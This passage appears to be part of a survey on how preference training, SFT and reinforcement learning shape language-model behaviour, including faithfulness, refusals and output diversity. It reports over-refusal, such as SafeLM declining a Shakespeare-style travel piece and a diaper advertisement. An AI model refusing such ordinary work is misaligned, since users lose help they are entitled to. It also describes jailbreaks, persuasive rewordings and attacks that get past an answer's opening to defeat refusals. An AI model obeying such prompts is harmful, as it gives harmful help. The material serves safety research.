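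The researchers propose that preference datasets label faithful summaries of harmful claims as the rejected answers, but their own check gives this only limited support. The Tülu 3 reward model usually scored the faithful response higher, though less often in safety-related pairs (78.6%) than in pairs without a settled answer (97.4%). Those responses came from fixed templates. When the researchers used real model outputs instead, the unfaithful responses scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

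DPO's effect also depends on which answers are preferred in its training pairs. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries of contradicting documents were preferred, and repeated only the DPO stage, the difference fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not test another preference method on the same data, so they can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the judgements.

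Prompting was a less dependable remedy. An instruction to report the source faithfully made most models more faithful but four of the 15 less so. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction ruled out these disclaimers by forbidding the model to add its own judgements, and the model's faithfulness on social and safety topics fell by 26 points.

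Real documents may also produce milder failures than these constructed documents do. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, between 37% and 46% of the summaries were unfaithful with a plain prompt. Nearly all the failures softened the claim, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed it. The posts had no matching versions with accepted claims, so this test can't show how much of the unfaithfulness was due to disagreement with the source.

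### Training on factual preferences

If general judgements give too little weight to accuracy, developers can collect preferences about accuracy alone. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) did this without human raters. They had a model write two similar summaries of each document, scored both with two automatic measures of factual accuracy, and kept a pair only if the measures agreed on which was more accurate. Then they trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

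For Reddit posts, the result was compared with preference training on people's overall judgements. The table shows AlignScore, a learned measure of how well a document supports its summary. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Before preference training | Overall human judgements | Factual preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

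Training on overall judgements made all three models less accurate by this measure, and training on factual preferences made them more accurate. But when ChatGPT compared the summaries for overall quality, it chose those from training on overall judgements about 60% of the time. Its explanations suggest that it favoured their extra detail, while the factually trained models left out details that they might have got wrong. Developers have to decide how much coverage to give up for accuracy, which will differ between a medical record and a news digest. Human checks would make the evidence stronger, since AlignScore and ChatGPT are automatic judges too.

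Ye and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar summaries improved accuracy more than training on very different pairs. When they trained BART on the BBC articles in XSum, its AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 with the most similar pairs and to 72.0 with the least similar. Similar pairs can also cause likelihood displacement in DPO, but any such effect here was evidently too small to cancel the benefit of isolating the factual error.

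Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, created their pairs by inserting errors into good summaries, replacing names and other factual details with false ones and adding unsupported information. Small insertions worked better than large ones, perhaps because a heavily altered summary differs from the original in style as well as accuracy. They also compared DPO with SFT on the good summaries, using instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The scores measure faithfulness, with a maximum of 1.

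| Parameters | Starting model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The rejected summaries helped the two smallest models, for which good examples alone were not enough. At 3 billion parameters and above, DPO had no advantage in faithfulness over SFT. These models had already gone through general post-training and were close to the maximum score, so the result may not hold for base models or harder documents. Still, for a developer who already has good summaries, SFT on them is the natural thing to try before paying for comparisons.

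## Open-ended requests and refusals

A source text limits what a good translation or summary can contain, but many requests to assistants have no source text. "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", for example, has many acceptable answers. The person asking also expects a direct, complete answer of sensible length, which web pages seldom give to a stranger's question. Some requests call for a refusal, and web text probably contains few refusals, because people who don't want to help a stranger online usually don't reply.

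### InstructGPT's human trial

The career question is one of the sample prompts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT. Most of the paper's prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. The test prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data.

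OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For SFT, it used about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by these labellers. For the reward model, it used 33,000 prompts, and the labellers ranked four to nine outputs for each, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The table shows how often they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other models of the same size.

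| Rival model | Preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, given only the request | 85% |
| GPT-3, with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the labellers' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The third row best measures what the preference data added because the same team wrote the SFT answers and ranked the outputs, unlike in Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries. The amounts of data still differed, and the researchers did not test whether tens of thousands more written answers would have closed the gap.

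Two of the researchers each spent only an hour looking for good few-shot prefixes, and the one used was chosen by reward model score. Ouyang and colleagues rank the SFT model above the prompted model overall, although the prompted model appears slightly closer to InstructGPT in the table, where the figures come from separate comparisons. Most of the test prompts were also in a style suited to InstructGPT, but the results were much the same with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

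The last two rows show how much the choice of SFT data matters. The FLAN and T0 versions were trained on about a million examples each and still did worse than the SFT model trained on 13,000 prompts. Public datasets consist largely of tasks that a program can score, and such tasks were a small part of what customers wanted.

Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had learned more than the tastes of the 40 people who trained it. But the labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and usually just one of them judged each comparison.

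### Truthfulness, toxicity and obedience

On tasks where the answer should come only from the text in the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The model also developed some faults. It accepted the false premise of a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and gave several possible reasons. It also hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody can predict this accurately and listed the possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

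InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and with an instruction to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The SFT model was the least toxic, but labellers liked its continuations least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

Preference training made the model follow instructions, including harmful ones, largely because the researchers chose to have labellers put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might cause harm. They acknowledge that the model usually does what the user asks "even if that could lead to harm in the real world". Preference training makes a model refuse only if the judgements it is trained on favour refusals.

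### Scores after each stage

Newer open models can be compared more finely because their developers publish a version from each training stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes models made from Llama 3.1 with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later family trained in the same order. Its Instruct models answer directly, and its Think models write out their reasoning first.

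The table gives scores after SFT, after DPO and for the final model, in that order. IFEval measures how often a model obeys rules that a program can check. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, with an adjustment for length. The safety score averages several tests, most of which measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
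|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |
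| Olmo 3 7B Think | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |

These results start at SFT, so they compare the later stages but don't measure the step from the base model. The study of short programs gives a rough guide for IFEval, where its best program for Olmo3 7B, using a checkpoint from before midtraining, scored 68.5%.

DPO's clearest effect was on chat preference. It raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 19 to 28 points in the five models that answer directly, while the final stage added less than 2 points or lowered the score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports similar gains from DPO for the 13B and 32B models of the previous Olmo generation. GPT-4o judged the training pairs for those models, and a language model also judges AlpacaEval 2, so part of the gain may come from learning what such judges score highly. This probably does not explain the whole effect, given the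 results of InstructGPT's human trial.

Most of the improvement on checkable rules came from SFT. Tülu 3's SFT data included about 30,000 requests with the kinds of rule that IFEval tests. When Lambert and colleagues removed the synthetic datasets they had written for instructions, mathematics and code, the 8B model's IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. DPO raised the 8B model's score by 8 points but had little effect on most of the larger and newer models.

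For Olmo 3 7B Think, the large gain on IFEval came from reinforcement learning, which didn't need DPO first. In shorter test runs, the score reached 82.8 when reinforcement learning directly followed SFT and 82.3 when DPO came between them. Preference judgements may be unnecessary for instructions that a program can check. But rewarding only rule-following can worsen how a model answers. When the Olmo developers used only IFEval-style rewards, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. To prevent this, they had to mix in other tasks, including chat scored by a language model.

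Olmo 3 also tested whether rejected replies add anything to good ones, which the translation studies did not. The developers paired each reply by Qwen3 32B with one by the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, without asking anyone to compare them. Further SFT on the stronger model's replies lowered a 7B model's average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The model evidently learned something from the contrast that it did not learn from the good replies alone, although the gains were mainly in reasoning, mathematics and code. Both methods made the model slightly worse on IFEval.

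### Refusing harmful requests

Safety often moved in the opposite direction from chat preference. It fell after DPO in all three Tülu models, in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, and in the 1B, 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, also tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B. They gave every version the same harmful requests from the benchmarks SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. A language model then marked each answer that gave substantial harmful help. The last column uses SORRY-Bench's own judge, which is stricter.

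| Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench: unsafe | AILuminate: unsafe | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came with SFT, and DPO then undid part of it. Two runs of the same SFT model gave 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, so differences of about a point mean little. However, the rise after DPO appears in both branches and with both judges. In the developers' own results, the 7B Instruct model's average safety score hardly changed after DPO, so an average over several tests can hide a change like this.

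The base model's unsafe rate was 39%, but the other 61% of its answers were not necessarily refusals. An answer counts as safe if it contains no substantial harmful help, so a base model that ignores the request and writes more questions passes. Training a model to be helpful can remove this accidental protection. When the Olmo developers applied reinforcement learning for general requests directly to the base model, its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 55.7%.

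After DPO, the refusal rate of Tülu 3's 8B model on openly harmful requests fell only from 98.4% to 94.4%. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a refusal, the rate fell from 88.3% to 69.7%, and then to 62.0% in the final model. A shortage of safety data is an unlikely cause of these drops, because about 15% of the available preference prompts concerned safety, compared with 12% of the SFT prompts.

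What the judges rewarded may explain this better. For OLMo 2, the developers asked GPT-4o to rate answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. None of these criteria directly covers whether the model should have declined. Training on human judgements can also reduce refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, cut refusals of harmful requests by 7 to 9 points, depending on the pretraining text.

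An instruction-tuned model will not necessarily refuse harmful requests, because refusals depend heavily on whether the developer includes examples of them in the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. In Tülu 3 8B, removing the safety datasets from supervised fine-tuning lowered the safety average from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other scores about the same.

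A careful prompt can supply such examples too. Latif and colleagues gave the base model each request without such a prompt, so prompting can do better than their 39%. In the earlier experiment on Llama-2 13B, the URIAL prompt prevented most unsafe answers to openly harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) suggests why so little text is enough. The researchers identified a direction in chat models' hidden states that controls refusal. In the corresponding base models, harmful requests already produced hidden states close to that direction and harmless requests did not, even though base models don't refuse by default. Pretraining seems to teach a model to recognise harmful requests, and a prompt or later training links that recognition to a refusal.

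### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. The URIAL result has this weakness because its test included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Needless refusals can also far outnumber justified ones in ordinary use when few requests are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model refuses 11% of the harmless ones, it refuses about 110 harmless requests for every harmful one.

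XSTest measures both errors with 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar words. On this test, Tülu 3 8B's accuracy rose from 90.4% after SFT to 92.4% after DPO and 93.3% in the final model, while its resistance to jailbreaks fell. The 70B model scored 91.1%, 94.9% and 92.4% at the same stages. DPO may therefore have made the models somewhat better at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones when both are plainly worded. But overall accuracy combines the two errors, so it doesn't show how many needless refusals disappeared.

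*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports needless refusals and compliance with harmful prompts separately for Hausa, a West African language. Adding DPO after SFT reduced needless refusals to 11% of harmless prompts, and the model still refused every harmful one. But the Hausa in the refusals got worse. Raters judged 32% to 45% of the SFT models' responses to harmful prompts to be of medium or high quality, while 94% to 95% of refusals after DPO were of low quality. The preference pairs contrasted a refusal with compliance, so the training rewarded refusing but not writing the refusal well.

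Training on safety examples can also make models too cautious. Latif and colleagues note that the models Bianchi and colleagues trained with added safety examples refused too many harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples from SafeLM, whose developers added safety material to its pretraining data. SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare because the style was not appropriate, and to design an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children.

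Lambert and colleagues found that training on contrasting prompts, which include harmless requests that resemble ones a model should decline, helped prevent needless refusals. These were SFT examples, so a model doesn't need preference training to learn the distinction. A prompt can also include a few such contrasts, but three or four examples cover very few of the ways harmless and harmful requests can resemble each other, as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person do.

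### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model that refuses reliably in tests may still have learned to refuse in a fragile way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied base and chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma and found that safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer. This fits the earlier finding that base and tuned models differ most at the start of an answer.

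Training can make a model refuse far more harmful requests by changing only how its answers begin. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 5% of the time, and that the rest of the answer matches the start 99% of the time. The model then refuses about 6% of such requests. If training raises the chance of a refusing start to 99% and changes nothing else, the model refuses 98% of them. But an answer that starts helpfully still continues helpfully 99% of the time.

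The training objective does little to change an answer beyond its opening words. In reinforcement learning, answers that begin by complying with a harmful request become so rare that the model hardly ever practises stopping partway through one. In DPO, the opening words alone can create a large margin between a refusal and a harmful answer, after which the pair has little influence on training. Anything that gets an answer past its usual opening can therefore defeat the refusal. Later fine-tuning that changes the opening can also weaken refusals, so Qi and colleagues propose a fine-tuning loss that limits changes to the probabilities of the first tokens.

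Newer methods are designed to extend the effect deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with preference training in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers, the staged method suppressed the unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, where ordinary DPO's effect has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with ordinary DPO. The staged models were also more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening of the answer.

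In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into unfinished answers, then examined the model's hidden states at the marker. These states clearly separated harmful from harmless answers, and the separation grew as the answers got longer. The hidden states of the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. A model's hidden states can evidently show that an answer is harmful while the model keeps writing it, and software could insert the marker to check an answer at any point.

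### What a prompt can supply

A prompt is often enough to get a strong base model to do a task. After SFT, the model can do it without a long prompt and handles follow-up questions better. This basic control doesn't require preference training, although preference training can improve the answers.

A prompt can also set the broad manner and format, such as a friendly tone or a numbered list. It is harder to specify in a prompt which of several good answers people would prefer. The strongest evidence for preference training is in these finer judgements, with InstructGPT's 73% win rate over SFT and the large gains on AlpacaEval. For rules that a program can check, SFT and reinforcement learning are more direct.

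Ruling out certain outputs requires training whenever users can write their own prompts or even rare failures would be serious. Examples of refusals in a prompt work well against openly harmful requests, but other text in the same prompt can easily weaken their effect. The most useful training is SFT on well-chosen refusals and near misses. Preference training can preserve or improve this behaviour only if the judges reward it. Developers can also start from a safer base model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded 11% of the time on a base model with safety material in its pretraining data, compared with 44% on a standard one.

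Training can also preserve a prompt's effect after the prompt is removed. Latif and colleagues put safety instructions in the prompt while training VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and removed them for testing. They rewarded refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, using only 30 training prompts. At each step, their method tried 30 slightly altered copies of the model and moved the weights towards the alterations that scored best. Unsafe responses to new prompts fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. The same language model judged the responses in both training and testing, so an independent judge might find a smaller gain.

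Training is most needed to make behavior hold up across prompts, but it still falls short there. Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 85.6 on IFEval but only 32.3 on IFBench, which tests rules the developers kept out of training. Some of the gap may be because those rules are harder. Turning on written reasoning in four small Qwen3 models, without changing their weights, raised their rates of unsafe responses by 2 to 9 points, though the difference at 8 billion parameters could be due to chance.

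Rewording harmful requests had a larger effect. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, some of them persuasive. As scored by the benchmark's own judge, Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 23.2% of the original requests and 58.5% of those rewritten with a logical argument. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate rose from 28.2% to 94.3% in the style with the highest rate. GPT-5.5's rate rose much less, from 17.0% to at most 26.1%. Its training may not fully explain this result, because OpenAI's filters also blocked some of the original requests.

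## What preference training costs

InstructGPT lost some of its ability to translate French, and several open models wrote less faithful summaries after DPO. Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for abilities a model loses when a developer trains it to behave as wanted. Preference training InstructGPT took little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used about 12 times as much computation for its reinforcement learning as for its SFT, but OpenAI had used about 60 times as much to pretrain GPT-3 as the reinforcement learning took.

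### Lost abilities

InstructGPT's scores also fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test how well a model answers questions about a passage, and on HellaSwag, which tests how well it picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would give people a reason to keep using models that are more capable but harder to control.

Their remedy was to continue some pretraining during reinforcement learning. The model maximises

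$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The first term is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. The second is the pretraining objective, computed on ordinary text and weighted by $\gamma$. Adding the second term reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, while labellers liked the model's answers about as much as before. The model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

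A stronger KL penalty worked less well than the pretraining term. It cut the reward substantially, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference. The penalty probably worked less well because it covers only the model's replies to the training prompts, over 96% of which were in English. A model can stay close to its starting point on those prompts and still drift on French, whereas the pretraining term includes many kinds of text.

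Later work measures these losses in more detail. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the fall in a model's average score over a set of benchmarks. This average can miss forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the individual questions that a model answers correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it.

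Some of those changes are luck. On questions with $k$ options, if a model's accuracy is $a_{\text{pre}}$ before training and $a_{\text{post}}$ after it, the researchers estimate the share of answers lost by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

The fraction estimates how many of the original answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, but 10% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Of the 10 points lost, the formula attributes 3 to chance and 7 to forgetting.

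In a study of almost 30 combinations of model and training, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Instruction tuning also brought gains, especially in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics also caused low to moderate forgetting, so the problem isn't limited to preference data. The study compares models before and after whole training pipelines, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

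A wrong answer after training doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) cites work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored abilities that had seemed lost. It attributes the lower forgetting of some methods to training on the model's own outputs, which reinforcement learning does and SFT normally doesn't. This can't be enough to prevent forgetting, because InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used the model's own outputs and still damaged its French. Averaging the weights from before and after training helped in one of the translation studies, but Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably prevent forgetting.

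### Why raters' choices narrow the outputs

A low $\beta$ already makes a model's answers more alike, by concentrating probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the judgements add a second pressure, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this *typicality bias* and model it as

$$r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + u(x,y)$$

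where $u$ is how good the output really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The starting model's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stands in for how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of preference training gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

If several outputs are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their old probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose a model can tell three equally funny jokes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $\alpha$ is 0.57. At $\beta = 1$, the new probabilities are 59%, 27% and 14%. At $\beta = 0.1$, they are 97%, 3% and 0.2%. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the choices it learns to predict are biased.

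To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. People still rated the response that was more probable under a base model as more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, although the more probable of two equally correct responses may also have been clearer. The estimates use average log probability per token and a rating scale, while the formula uses whole outputs and rewards, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

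### Variety after each stage

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful measurements of how RLHF affects the variety of a model's outputs, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B on Reddit summaries and general instructions, sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. They measured variety in wording, meaning and whether the outputs contradicted one another. RLHF gave substantially less varied outputs for the same input than SFT did. On some measures, its outputs for different inputs were also more alike.

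With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF models that lost variety also did better than the SFT models, both on inputs like the training data and on unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. Each RLHF model started from the matching SFT model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the preference stage.

Newer results suggest that SFT is at least as important. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the 7B Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks at successive stages of post-training. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

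| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning straight from the base model | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's SFT data came from only two other models, which probably explains its early loss of variety. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT version and regained some variety when its developers trained it on data from more sources. DPO then removed much of what it had regained. How much variety preference training removes therefore depends on how much SFT has left. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that SFT can bring a model's variety closer to that of its target by either raising or lowering it, since some models start out too varied.

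The models in the last row kept their variety partly because training had changed them less, so they are weak evidence that rewards are harmless without the other stages. On GSM8K, they answered between 49% and 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83% of the fall in variety remained on IFEval, so the model had also narrowed its range of good answers. Only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

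The loss of variety is also easy to miss, because stories can vary more in wording while varying less in meaning. On story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, but a reader who asked for several stories would get much the same one each time.

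*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a steadier pattern in the earlier OLMo 2 7B, where variety fell after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Narrow outputs are most harmful when a task calls for unpredictability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, a number that people also choose too often, and Meta's own version chose 7 most of the time. The base models already slightly preferred 7, so post-training amplified a habit they had learned from text.

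When asked for ten numbers in a row, the post-trained models usually avoided repeating any. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, as did the base models' sequences.

West and Potts then had the models play two games against a program that had access to the probability of each move. In rock paper scissors, any predictable player loses to such an opponent. In hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the most likely one. The table gives wins minus losses, as a percentage of rounds, for models with 70 billion parameters.

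| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, final | −34 | −34 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50 | −38 |

SFT and DPO both made the model more predictable. In rock paper scissors, DPO's effect was about twice as large as SFT's, while in hide and seek SFT's was slightly larger. The 8-billion-parameter versions ranked in a similar order. A developer who needs random moves can call a random number generator, but predictability would still matter in a negotiation, where an opponent can exploit it.

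The researchers also held poetry contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models. People judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate comparisons. The base model wrote the most original poem in every contest, but never the most pleasant, and won on overall preference once. Across all the poems, preference had a weak positive correlation with pleasantness (0.34) and almost none with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would favour pleasant poems. With only 60 poems, this evidence about taste is just suggestive.

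### Recovering variety with a prompt

Changing the sampling settings often doesn't make the output more varied. The *temperature* divides the model's scores for each token before sampling, so raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, when a prompt called for an even choice among options, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the top option led by more than 14 on the natural-log scale, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

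Preference-trained models can state a distribution that they fail to sample from. Zhang and colleagues use this in a method they call *verbalized sampling*. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The most typical reply to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, but the most typical reply to the request for five is a spread of jokes, so a model with narrow outputs can still produce variety.

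In one test, the researchers asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". A direct request produced three stories in a row in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one story about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

The base version of Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4% for variety in its poems. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so preference training roughly halved the variety left after SFT. Verbalized sampling kept the score at about 30% throughout, or two-thirds of the base model's.

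Part of the gain comes from asking for several outputs at once. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities mattered more. The basic method also lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changes to sampling or prompts were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the problem cannot be solved after training. But their main evidence is that turning off the Think models' written reasoning didn't restore variety, and they didn't test verbalized sampling. The results are compatible if a good prompt can recover much, but not all, of the lost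 variety.

### Predicting what people do

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human participants, for example to try out a survey or an experiment. A good stand-in has to make the same mistakes as people, as well as the same correct choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants.

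Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and how they responded. In one experiment, participants press one key if a string of letters is a real word, such as "seaplane", and another if it is not, such as "bunkpunk". The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the key the person pressed, using the same kind of log loss as in pretraining.

This measure penalises overconfidence. If 70% of people choose option A, a model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives A a probability of 95% also ranks A first, but its average loss is 0.93.

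Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average difference ($d$) was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, both small by the usual conventions. But the gap for instruction-tuned models has grown in successive Qwen generations, even though the base models became better at predicting people.

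| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models ($d$) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

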